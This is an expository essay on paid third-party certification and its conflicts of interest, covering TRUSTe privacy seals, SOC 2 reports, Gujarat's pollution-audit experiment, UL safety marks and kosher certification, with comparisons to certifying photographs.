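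Studies so far disagree about the reform's effect. Drexler and Polacek find that the extra use of private ratings by the large insurers hardest hit by the reform peaked in 2021 and had disappeared by 2025, which is consistent with the tighter supervision. Gschossmann and colleagues, who measure the effect differently, find that it kept growing after the reform. The NAIC also gave its staff the power to challenge individual ratings from January 2026. Drexler and Polacek describe that power as in effect, but KBRA's *Private Credit* reports a delay. In September 2026, the NAIC was planning further checks on the ratings and valuations of insurers' private credit, according to *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026). It is also considering whether to bar rating firms with persistent problems.

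## Website privacy seals: a certificate that attracted worse sites

American websites began buying privacy seals in the late 1990s to reassure visitors who worried about what would happen to their names, email addresses and card numbers. A privacy seal resembles the badge on a signed photograph more than a bond rating does. It has a single grade, and members of the public rely on it after glancing at it for a second or two. Outsiders could later check how the sites behaved, so the seals allow an unusually direct test of whether a paid certifier separates good applicants from bad ones.

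### What TRUSTe and BBBOnLine sold

In 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, surveyed more than 1,400 commercial websites. In its general sample of US sites, 92% collected personal information but only 14% said anything about how they used it. The FTC held off asking Congress for a general privacy law and urged the industry to regulate itself. A year later, *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (Landesberg and Mazzarella, 1999), the FTC's report to Congress, described the new seal programmes as an encouraging development.

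TRUSTe was the first of these programmes. The CommerceNet Consortium and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, founded it as a non-profit, and within about two years it had more than 500 licensed sites. Members had to tell visitors what data they collected, offer some choice over its use, and answer complaints. TRUSTe reviewed members' privacy statements and tracked marked entries in their databases to check whether members removed people who asked to be removed. If it suspected a breach, it could call in an auditing firm.

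BBBOnLine, a subsidiary of the Council of Better Business Bureaus, launched its seal in March 1999 and had 42 sites by July. Applicants filled in a compliance questionnaire, agreed to a process for settling disputes, and paid between $150 and $3,000 a year depending on their sales. Within a decade the top annual fee had reached $7,000 at BBBOnLine and $7,999 at TRUSTe. In both programmes, sites seeking a seal paid the certifier, as bond issuers pay rating agencies.

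The FTC told Congress that privacy legislation was "not appropriate at this time", but conceded that few sites had joined a seal programme and that it was too early to judge how well the programmes would enforce their rules. The economist Benjamin Edelman later described this as an endorsement of seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation. The FTC's *Prepared Statement* (2000) to Congress described the decision more cautiously, saying that the majority had wanted to give self-regulation more time. By then the FTC was recommending a law, a change that a dissenting commissioner, in the FTC's *Privacy Online*, called a reversal. Congress did not pass one, and the certifiers continued to sell seals.

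### When a seal tells a visitor anything

Adverse selection occurs when worse candidates seek a certificate more eagerly than better ones. Insurers worry about a similar problem, because bad drivers want more cover than good ones. Most people will register with a famous shop whether or not it displays a seal, so the seal brings it little extra business. A site that plans to spam its users has more to gain from looking respectable. Careful checking would keep that site out, but a certifier that mostly trusts what applicants say will end up with too many such members.

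Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, turned this worry into a test. Let *t* mean that a site is trustworthy and *s* that it holds a seal. Before seeing the seal, a visitor thinks the site is trustworthy with probability P(t). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability after seeing it:

P(t | s) = P(s | t) P(t) / [P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t)].

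The seal is good news only if P(t | s) is greater than P(t). Dividing both by P(t) and rearranging, this requires

P(s | t) > P(s | t) P(t) + P(s | not t) P(not t).

The right-hand side is the share of all sites that hold the seal, which is a weighted average of the rate among good sites and the rate among bad ones. The rate among good sites can exceed that average only if it also exceeds the rate among bad sites, so the condition reduces to

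P(s | t) > P(s | not t).

A privacy seal should raise a visitor's trust in a site only if good sites hold it more often than bad ones. If bad sites hold it more often, visitors should trust a site less for displaying it. An equivalent test is whether sites with the seal are trustworthy more often than sites without it. Likewise, a Content Credentials badge should raise a viewer's confidence in a picture only if authentic pictures carry one more often than deceptive pictures do.

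### Half a million sites

To apply the test, Edelman needed to know which sites were actually trustworthy. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company that rated websites for safety. Its automated systems entered a different single-use email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. They also installed each program a site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned it for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups, attacks on the visitor's browser and links to other bad sites.

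Edelman matched these results with the certifiers' membership lists for more than 500,000 of the web's most popular sites, as ranked by a large American internet provider.

| Seal | Trustworthy sites | Untrustworthy sites | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| TRUSTe | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

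Of the 516,183 trustworthy sites, 874 (0.17%) held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 50 (0.38%) of the 13,198 untrustworthy ones. Untrustworthy sites were therefore more than twice as likely to have the seal, and TRUSTe failed the test. Seeing the seal should have raised a visitor's estimate of the chance that a site was untrustworthy from 2.5%, the rate across the provider's list, to 5.4%. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, as were most sites on the list.

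The link between TRUSTe's seal and untrustworthiness remained when Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org. A more serious possibility is that members ran complicated sites, which have more ways to fail an automated test, so Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. The link was still statistically significant, but the coefficient was about half as large as in the comparison without controls (−0.19 against −0.36), so complexity may account for part of the gap.

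BBBOnLine did better. Trustworthy sites were about 2.4 times as likely as untrustworthy ones to hold its seal. But the sample was small. Three of its 287 members were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected at the average rate, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Edelman writes that the favourable result also held among complex sites, although the paper's table shows a negative coefficient for it.

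Industry sources told Edelman that BBBOnLine succeeded because it examined applicants in detail. It required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, which had its own requirements, whereas TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments. The extra work created a backlog. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 privacy certificates when Edelman wrote, and it stopped accepting new applicants to the programme soon afterwards. Its less demanding "Reliability" seal had some 50,000 members, who were somewhat less trustworthy than those with the privacy seal. BBBOnLine could certify more members by checking each one less, and news organisations that examine individual pictures face the same trade-off.

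### TRUSTe's enforcement, and its reply

Edelman also looked at what TRUSTe did after issuing a seal. The company had reported two revocations in ten years. Its public log listed 3,416 complaints since January 2003, and TRUSTe had concluded that none of them required a member to change its practices or privacy statement, or justified an on-premises audit. In its terms of use, TRUSTe told visitors not to rely on its certifications.

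TRUSTe (2006) responded to an earlier version of the study. It said that it rejected 12% of applicants on average and that every site it certified had to make changes first. It also said that complaints had led to severe sanctions, including the public termination of Gratis Internet, which the New York Attorney General later sued. The claim about sanctions is hard to reconcile with the complaint log. According to Edelman, TRUSTe investigated Gratis in 2004 and cleared it, and the Attorney General's case then revealed that the company had sold the personal details of 7.2 million users in violation of its own privacy policy.

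A 12% refusal rate doesn't show that the seal is reliable. Suppose 1% of good sites and 3% of bad ones apply, and the certifier refuses half of the bad applicants and none of the good ones. Even then, 1.5% of all bad sites get the seal, compared with 1% of good ones. How strict a certifier must be depends on who applies, so a refusal rate alone is weak evidence of accuracy.

The point about changes is a better defence. If TRUSTe made its members behave better than they otherwise would have, their users benefited, and comparing members with non-members could not show that benefit. Carolyn Hodge, commenting on the reply in defence of TRUSTe, wrote that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies and TRUSTe's was to make companies change. But a visitor deciding whether to type in an email address needs to know how the site behaves now, and a certifier that sees its job as reforming companies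 has a reason to keep badly behaved members.

TRUSTe also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. It conceded that its own programme would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". The two did measure different things. TRUSTe checked whether a site disclosed its practices and kept to them, so a site could send hundreds of emails a week and still qualify. One member, Maxmoolah, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share addresses, and a single test address there received 485 emails in a week. Edelman replies that visitors read the seal as a sign of general good conduct. In an earlier study, Robert LaRose and Nora Rifon applied a test closer to the certifiers' own standard. They scored 200 sites by hand and found that the privacy policies of sites with seals allowed more invasive data collection than those of sites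 without.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. SiteAdvisor was a for-profit company offering another way to judge websites, so a poor result for TRUSTe suited its business. However, its automated tests treated all sites alike, and some of the examples were hard to dispute. For example, Direct Revenue, whose advertising software could install itself without consent, was being sued by the New York Attorney General. TRUSTe replied that Direct Revenue and Maxmoolah had left the programme, and that a database error had put a third site, FunWebProducts, on its member list. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman responded that Direct Revenue had been a member for at least eight months and Maxmoolah for at least thirteen, and that some of the mistaken listings had lasted seventeen months or longer.

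### How a worthless seal stays in business

TRUSTe had about as many members in 2006 as in 2001. In a market of well-informed buyers, its seal should have disappeared. Visitors would have learned to ignore it, sites would have stopped paying, and TRUSTe would have had to improve or close. Edelman offers two explanations for why the seal survived.

One explanation is that some users learn slowly and judge a seal by the sites that held it in earlier years. TRUSTe's founding members were trustworthy companies that wanted an alternative to threatened FTC regulation, so the prospect of a law helped prompt even this voluntary scheme. Well-known sites such as Microsoft and eBay displayed the seal, and later members could benefit from its reputation. If this explanation is right, members should become less trustworthy on average over time. None of the 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy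 by SiteAdvisor's measure, compared with 1.8% of 1,467 members in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These figures are less reliable than the main result because Edelman had to judge past members by their later behaviour. The early figures would miss any bad site that closed before SiteAdvisor could test it.

The other explanation is that some users never learn. A seal can pay for itself even if most visitors ignore it. Suppose a site with 100,000 visitors a year pays $5,000 for a seal, 2% of them register because of it, and each registration is worth $3. The seal brings in $6,000 whether or not the certifier checked anything. Companies can measure a seal's effect by showing it to some visitors at random and hiding it from others.

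The case for private media certification rests partly on the hope that buyers will pay more for certified work. Edelman cites Michael Baye and John Morgan's research on price-comparison websites, which found that merchants with seals could charge more without losing customers. Together with TRUSTe's record, this suggests that a price premium can reflect buyers' trust in a certificate even if the certificate is inaccurate.

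### The FTC returns to TRUSTe

In November 2014, the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe, fifteen years after the agency had described seals as a promising form of self-regulation. TRUSTe had told the public that it rechecked every member each year, but the FTC's complaint alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013 and had misrepresented itself as a non-profit. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 and to file detailed reports on some of its practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014). The final order, which the FTC (2015) announced the following March, barred the company from misrepresenting its certification process or its corporate status.

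TRUSTe said it missed less than 10% of the reviews due, which implies that more than 10,000 were due over the period. According to a news article reproduced in PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014), the missed reviews involved members on multiyear contracts, most of whom had two-year contracts and so were reviewed every other year. The case therefore doesn't show that TRUSTe had stopped checking sites, or that the sites it missed were bad. But visitors couldn't tell which sites TRUSTe had reviewed that year, and the practice lasted about seven years before a public agency penalised it.

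The FTC could act because TRUSTe had broken a promise. It would have been harder to act against a certifier that promised less. Edelman proposed making certifiers liable when they negligently certify bad sites, or having regulators collect and publish complaints about certified sites. Either rule would apply to the certifier and leave websites free to go without a seal. A government could regulate media certifiers in the same way without requiring anyone to sign photographs.

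### Security reports for software companies

Accountants now worry about a similar problem in business software. A company that stores other companies' data can hire an accountant to examine its security controls and write a SOC 2 report, which its customers often require by contract. Dozens of software vendors now help companies prepare for the examination, and some promise a report within weeks or even hours. They refer clients to accounting firms willing to work at that speed, which pressures other accounting firms to cut their fees. In the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026), one auditor describes reports that differ only in the client's logo.

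In an interview for the Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* (2026), Amy Pawlicki said the biggest problem was that vendors were allegedly drafting boilerplate reports for accountants who signed them without examining anything. Pawlicki, a vice president of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which oversees the standards, stressed that most firms hire credible accountants and do the work properly. There is no count here comparable to Edelman's, and the established firms raising the alarm are losing business to cheaper ones. The AICPA has nevertheless changed how accountants inspect one another's work. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) reports that the AICPA now tells inspectors that checking a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. When they see warning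 signs, they may pull about five files from different partners and look for identical risk assessments and tests.

SOC 2 reports have safeguards that TRUSTe's seal lacked. State law requires a licensed accountant to sign each report, and the customer receives a detailed document that a competent security team can read and reject. But a customer who wants the report only to meet a contract requirement may not read it closely, and the firm being examined still chooses and pays the accountant.

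## Pollution audits in Gujarat: changing who picks and pays the auditor

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires many of its most polluting factories to file a yearly report from an outside auditor. Until 2015 the factories chose and paid these auditors themselves, much as software companies hire the accountants who write their SOC 2 reports. In 2009 the state's regulator let four economists test whether the reports became more truthful when a random half of a group of factories could no longer choose their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment. The economists knew of no earlier reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

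### Compulsory audits at cut prices

The audits began after farmers sued the state government in 1995 for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's brief *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie is a non-profit that helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court responded by ordering plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, sampled the waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A plant that filed no report could be closed and lose its water and electricity.

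Despite the scheme's safeguards, a plant could shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors who wanted more business had a reason to be lenient. Audit teams needed science or engineering degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could serve the same plant for only three years in a row. The board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

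Audit prices were low enough to suggest that many auditors weren't doing the work. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or $200 to $300 at the time. Plants that disclosed what they paid had spent 24,000 rupees on average, but an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Unless the auditors were working at a loss, they were skipping measurements and filling in the numbers some other way.

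The board thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review. Manufacturers then asked the court to scrap the audits, arguing that the board ignored them. In 2010 the court refused and told the board to stop letting the data "collect dust in the archives", as a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016) recounts. The law gave plants a reason to buy a report but not to want an accurate one. In a companion paper, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in this market. That supports the idea that plants will pay more for a reputable auditor, though the premium was evidently too small to keep most auditors honest.

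### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 small and medium-sized plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and moved 233 to new ones, which required each plant to accept an auditor the researchers picked at random. Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool the researchers had raised, regardless of what they reported. The fee was enough to cover the sampling and leave a small profit.

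Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same outlets by the same methods. Auditors knew that their readings might be checked, but not at which plants. If an auditor invented the readings for ten plants, each with a one-in-five chance of a second visit, there was an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that none of them would be revisited.

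In the second year, auditors also earned more for accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

(auditor's reading − second reading) / standard deviation of the second readings,

and then averaged the results into one score per auditor, on which zero meant perfect agreement. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed at 45,000.

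Near the end of that year, the colleges also took second measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had not been told this might happen. The researchers could then compare both kinds of audit with independent measurements.

### False reports and real emissions

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre for soot and dust in chimney gases. In the second measurements, 59% of the plants exceeded it. Auditors had reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit for 73% of the plants, but only 19% belonged there. A reading in that band kept a plant out of trouble without looking suspiciously low. Auditors also reported some plants as far dirtier than they were, presumably because inventing a passing figure cost less than measuring the real one.

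Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings were within the legal limits in the second measurements, compared with almost 85% in the auditors' reports. Duflo and colleagues treat the difference, 29% of readings, as false reports of compliance. Under the new rules, that share fell by roughly 80%, to about 5%.

Advance notice of audits may explain some of the 29%, but probably not all of it. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, so an honest auditor might record a lower figure than a surprise visitor would. But plants under the new rules also knew the date and had, if anything, more reason to clean up for it, and the gap there was much smaller. Cleaning up for a day also wouldn't readily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit.

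The new scheme might also have attracted better auditors. To check, the researchers looked at audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once, as 15 of the 34 firms did in the second year. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Comparing their readings with the second measurements gave an estimate in the same direction, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance. Still, it is hard to blame the false reports on incompetence or bad character when the same firms reported so differently in the same season depending on who had hired them.

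About six months after the last audits, a survey found that average pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. The reduction came mainly from water pollutants and from the dirtiest plants. Part of the difference is due to a few extreme readings at plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the board's enforcement, which gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to fear accurate audits. When the board acted on readings above ten times the limit, it issued closure notices or cut off utilities more than 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time when it acted on readings below 1.5 times the limit.

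The reform did not improve coverage. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in either group filed no report, despite the threat of closure. Some had shut or changed their products, and others disputed that the rule applied to them, but the researchers also saw signs that especially dirty plants under the old rules were avoiding filing. So even where the law required a report, a missing one could have an innocent explanation or be a sign of heavy pollution.

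### Which change did the work

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. They also doubted that the parts would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable, and occasional re-checks would do little to offset that. An auditor who was paid more but not supervised could keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. Auditors assigned at random but paid the old price could not afford the sampling.

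There is some evidence on the separate parts of the new rules, though it doesn't come from random assignment. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at plants under the new rules when bonuses for accuracy began, but not at plants under the old rules. Audit firms that had recently been re-checked with a second measurement at a plant under the old rules also reported more accurately at other such plants, which suggests that the fear of a re-check mattered too.

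The study lasted two years, and most of its plants were textile factories in one state. Duflo and colleagues warn that the results might fade if the colleges doing the re-checks began to collude with auditors. Honest audits cost nearly twice what plants had been paying. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant, including equipment to reduce pollution, and produced $7,300 in benefits. Most of the benefits went to people who breathed the air and used the water, so a plant deciding for itself would have had little reason to pay more for a stricter audit.

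### What Gujarat kept

In 2012 the board's leaders approved random assignment of auditors, fixed fees and expert re-checks. The High Court also had to approve the changes, so they took effect only in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors so that neither plants nor officials can choose them, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from the research network behind the experiment. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) records that the board was still assigning auditors by lot that year.

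J-PAL's press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that auditors' work would be double-checked, but 3ie found that by 2019 officials were only reading the reports and not sending anyone to repeat the measurements. Officials gave no reason, but 3ie suggests a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors. The state government had abolished 223 of the board's posts in 2018, which left it with less capacity for re-checks.

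India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), later examined the reports of 26 industrial units for 2017 to 2019, after random assignment had begun. CAG's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 audit of air pollution control in Gujarat, describes mismatches between the auditors' figures and those from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. Only six reports calculated a plant's total emissions, five of them incorrectly. The board had not questioned the missing figures or published the reports, and CAG concluded that this defeated the "very purpose" of the scheme.

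CAG does not give the size or direction of the mismatches, and its sample included refineries and power stations, which are very different from the small textile mills in the experiment. The state government also replied that the legal limits apply to a pollutant's concentration, not its total amount. So the audit doesn't establish that false reporting returned to its old level. No one seems to have published a repeat of the original comparison under the scheme Gujarat actually adopted, and the 80% improvement was measured under the full package, including the re-checks and bonuses.

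Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered similar reforms but continued to let plants certify their own compliance. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued nationwide audit rules. The rules call for random assignment, but an auditor's listed duties also include audits assigned by a project's owner, and fees are left to later guidelines. The rules forbid auditors to have financial ties to the projects they inspect. Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that they do not mention the conflict of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid. In March 2026 the ministry put the National Productivity Council, a government body, in charge of the scheme. The council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* still lists the application forms for auditors as coming soon.

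### Re-checking a photograph

Measuring a chimney's emissions a second time helps check an auditor's report because the factory is still running. Emissions vary from day to day, but if an auditor's figures are consistently lower than someone else's, chance soon becomes an unlikely explanation.

Part of the check on a signed photograph is much easier to repeat. Software can test the hash and signature of every file in moments, so there is no need to check only a 20% sample. But these tests cannot show whether the scene was staged. A flood, for example, may have drained away ten days later, so nobody can photograph it again. An investigator checking the content has to work quickly, before witnesses' memories fade and people delete their own pictures.

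Devices are more like chimneys because they remain available to test. An examiner could buy a certified phone from an ordinary shop without telling the manufacturer, then try to make it sign a picture of a screen or a file that never came from its sensor. Certifiers who judge content could be tested with planted fakes. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which a supervisor secretly changes the facts and sees whether the inspector reports the change. Similarly, a tester could submit 100 staged photographs under the names of ordinary customers and count how many the certifier passed. The tester would know the right answers, but the result would be useful only if the staged pictures resembled those that real forgers submit.

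Random assignment is harder to transfer. A Gujarati plant had to accept the auditor it was assigned because the law required an audit. A photographer who is assigned a strict certifier can hire another or publish the picture unsigned, and the people with the most to hide have the most reason to do so. Someone would therefore have to require a certificate from the assigned certifier. An insurer could require one before paying a claim, and a group of newspapers could require one for the freelance pictures they buy, with a common fund to pay the certifiers. For pictures that strangers post online, only the platforms or a legislature could impose such a rule.

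## Product safety and kosher marks: private certification that has lasted

In Gujarat, neither the factories nor their auditors lost much when a report was false. The best historical evidence that private certification can work comes from two American trades where the people who relied on certifiers did lose something when a certification was wrong. Underwriters Laboratories (UL) has tested electrical goods and fire equipment since 1894, and Jewish agencies have certified packaged food as kosher since the 1920s. The firms being inspected pay these certifiers, as bond issuers pay rating agencies, but people who depend on the marks still trust them.

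### Fire insurers as customers

William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, much of it new and unproven. He then opened a small laboratory in the city with $350 of equipment and signed its first test report in March 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. The company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc* records 75 tests in the first year and 1,000 in the first five, on sockets, switches, wires and supposedly fireproof materials. The laboratory published its first list of approved devices in 1898. In 1901 it became Underwriters Laboratories, Inc., named after its new sponsor, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of fire insurers.

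A family buying a lamp in 1900 could not test the wiring and had little reason to pay someone who could. Suppose a badly made switch burns down one house in 10,000 each year, and each fire causes $3,000 in damage. The risk costs each household an average of 30 cents a year, far too little to justify a $500 test. An insurer that covers 50,000 such houses expects five fires and $15,000 in claims a year, far more than the test costs.

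Insurers also had less to fear from the copying that may have pushed rating agencies to charge issuers. They backed the laboratory jointly, and each gained when others learned which switches were safe, because fewer buildings burned. Households benefited without paying. UL's *The Engineer and the World's Fair* (2019) quotes Merrill's 1913 boast of helping "manufacturers and buyers and users and property-owners everywhere".

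A published list helps an insurer's inspector more than a shopper, who needs to see the result on the product. Merrill started a label service in 1906, apparently after noticing how easy it was to sell bogus fire equipment. By 1923 more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried a UL mark, and the marks now appear on more than 22 billion products a year, according to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*.

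The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) set requirements for testing laboratories in its rule *Safety Testing or Certification of Certain Workplace Equipment and Materials* (Federal Register, 1988). The rule largely codified existing practice. The laboratory tests a product against a written safety standard and, if it passes, lets the manufacturer label it. Inspectors then visit the factory to check that the products still meet the standard. They also check products in use for misplaced labels and for any that passed in the laboratory but prove unsafe at work. Without these inspections, a manufacturer could submit one well-made sample and ship something cheaper. OSHA expected some laboratories to need better follow-up before they could qualify.

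Manufacturers pay for all this, but the fee is a very small part of what a product costs them. OSHA judged that even a large fee increase would probably not make them give up testing. A manufacturer therefore saves little by using a cheaper laboratory, though it may still want a faster one, since it cannot sell the product while it waits.

### How voluntary is the UL mark?

UL had been labelling products for more than sixty years when OSHA was created, so federal workplace rules cannot explain how the mark began, though they did entrench it. By the 1980s, 23 provisions in OSHA's standards named UL, a laboratory called Factory Mutual, or both. Thirteen of these allowed approval only from the laboratories they named, for items such as scaffold hoists and fire extinguishers on trucks carrying explosives.

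Other laboratories complained that this cost them business, and one in Baltimore sued. OSHA settled the case in 1983 by promising to work on a new rule, but it had not finished four years later, when a judge gave it 120 days to do so. The 1988 rule removed the two names and let any laboratory apply for recognition. UL did not object, and its representative had told a hearing, "We don't want to be singled out." UL and Factory Mutual received temporary recognition for five years, after which they had to apply for renewal.

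OSHA considered letting laboratories declare themselves qualified, but decided against it after commenters warned that incompetent laboratories would sell labels and undercut the rest. So private laboratories test the products, but a government agency decides whose mark counts in American workplaces. OSHA now requires certification for electrical products and 38 other types of product.

Some local governments rely on private certification in their own rules. One municipal code treats conformity with Underwriters Laboratories (UL) standards as prima facie evidence of safety, which is enough unless someone proves otherwise. Another forbids the sale of electrical devices that neither UL nor the town's inspector has approved. The City of St. Paul (2023) accepts the labels of several testing laboratories but rejects the European CE mark, on the ground that manufacturers award it to themselves.

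OSHA's economic analysis gives a rough idea of how much the mark depends on workplace rules. OSHA estimated that manufacturers would have $20 billion to $30 billion worth of products tested for safety, of which only $2 billion to $3 billion, about a tenth, fell under its standards. Not all of the other testing was voluntary. Manufacturers also had products tested to satisfy building codes and liability insurers, or to improve the product, and OSHA did not separate these reasons. In the market affected by OSHA's rules, UL took about $50 million of the $70 million to $100 million in sales, and being named in those rules can only have helped it.

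Insurers created the mark, and governments later made it hard for manufacturers to do without it. The first decades are therefore fair evidence for private certification. The mark's presence on almost every appliance today is weaker evidence, because a manufacturer that dropped it would have trouble with building inspectors as well as customers.

It is harder to establish how often UL is wrong. OSHA concluded that the existing system had produced safe equipment, but it gave no failure rate, and much of the testimony it cited came from laboratories and manufacturers. It said only that it might audit approved products later. UL (2019) reports that total fire losses in 1922 dismayed the National Board's members despite years of prevention work, but those losses don't show how often UL was wrong, because people can also start fires without faulty equipment. The evidence for UL's accuracy is therefore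 mostly historical. The insurers who would have paid for its mistakes continued to support it.

### Kosher meat and the limits of inspection by the state

Food is kosher if it complies with Jewish dietary law, which covers ingredients, the slaughter of animals and the equipment used in preparation. A shopper cannot see any of this in the finished product. A test for salt can show that some meat is not kosher, but it cannot prove that meat is kosher.

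Sellers passed off non-kosher meat as kosher. In an essay for the Cato Institute, the law professor Timothy Lytton cites a 1925 estimate by New York City's Department of Markets that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. Trade and consumer groups put the figure between 50% and 65%. The kosher trade was also violent. The Jerusalem Post's *Super supervisors* recounts that in 1914 a hired gunman killed Bernard Baff, a poultry dealer who had testified against price-fixers.

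Jewish communities in Europe had controlled the kosher meat trade through state-backed councils. Lytton argues in *Jewish Foodways and Religious Self-Governance* that religious liberty and free markets undermined this arrangement in America. A butcher who disliked one congregation's rulings could join another or help found one.

New York passed a law against kosher fraud in 1915 but never had enough people to enforce it. By the late 1930s the city and state together employed 16 inspectors for 18,000 kosher establishments in New York City. At five visits a day each, the inspectors would have needed most of a year to see every establishment once.

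### Certifiers who check one another

Packaged food reduced the incentive to cheat. Kosher slaughter takes skilled labour for every animal, so a butcher who cheats saves money on each pound sold. A factory making cake mix needs one thorough inspection and then visits that may be weekly or only annual. It spreads that cost over hundreds of thousands of boxes, so cheating saves it almost nothing.

The Union of Orthodox Jewish Congregations, known as the OU, began certifying food in 1924. *Kosher Without Law* (Sigman, 2004) reports that the OU first planned to pay for supervision itself to avoid a conflict of interest, but ended up charging food companies. By the time Sigman wrote, the fees probably supported most of the OU's other work. The fee usually depends on the cost of inspection, and Jewish law forbids a certifier to hold a stake in the business it certifies.

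A kosher agency first asks a company to list every ingredient, supplier and cleaning agent, and to describe what else the plant makes. The contract forbids the company from changing ingredients or processes without written consent. Inspectors return unannounced. One agency's administrator told Sigman that inspectors should search the garbage at the start and end of a visit, to learn what the company normally throws away and what it hoped to hide.

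Companies could still shop for a lenient agency. The United States has more than 300 kosher certifiers, and one person in the trade told Sigman that about 70% of them fell outside the Orthodox mainstream. Yet five agencies have more than 80% of the market. Lenient certificates are easy to buy but have little value, for a reason that doesn't apply to bond ratings.

Kosher certifiers check one another because certified foods go into other certified foods. Ice cream contains vanilla extract, and if the vanilla is not kosher, neither is the ice cream. The agency that certifies the ice cream must ask about the standards of the agency that certified the vanilla and decide whether to trust it. A vanilla maker that picks a lax certifier loses the ice cream makers as customers. The same agency may certify vanilla for one company and cookies for another, so competing agencies check each other's work.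 A bond issuer, by contrast, can take a single favorable rating directly to investors without a second agency having to accept it.

Customers also check kosher labels. About 12 million Americans buy food because it is kosher, and only 8% of them are religious Jews, but that minority has the most to lose from a mistake, which is a religious harm to them and can also contaminate the pots and dishes in a kosher kitchen. These customers telephone the agencies about suspicious labels and pass warnings around their synagogues. *Kashrus Magazine* pays readers $10 for reporting an unfamiliar symbol or a mislabelled product. People who buy kosher food for other reasons, such as a milk allergy, benefit from this vigilance without taking part in it.

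The size of the leading agencies also protects them from pressure by their clients. More than 10,000 American companies make kosher food, so few of them have the power over a large agency that the mortgage banks had over rating agencies. Lytton adds that the agencies' staff share a religious commitment to getting the answer right, and that many live among the people who eat the food. Certifiers of photographs can't count on having staff with that commitment or those ties to consumers.

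These observant customers have also led companies to certify far more food than they buy themselves. A market study from the early 1990s found that nearly half the products in supermarkets in the north-eastern United States were certified kosher. In 2000, shoppers who wanted kosher food accounted for only about 3% of the $150 billion spent on certified products. The other buyers did not mind the symbol, and many never noticed it. Companies paid for certification because it was cheap and because a few extra sales in big cities could win a product better shelf space. A marketing manager at Duncan Hines recalled that sales of its cake mix to ordinary shoppers rose 40% in the two months after certification.

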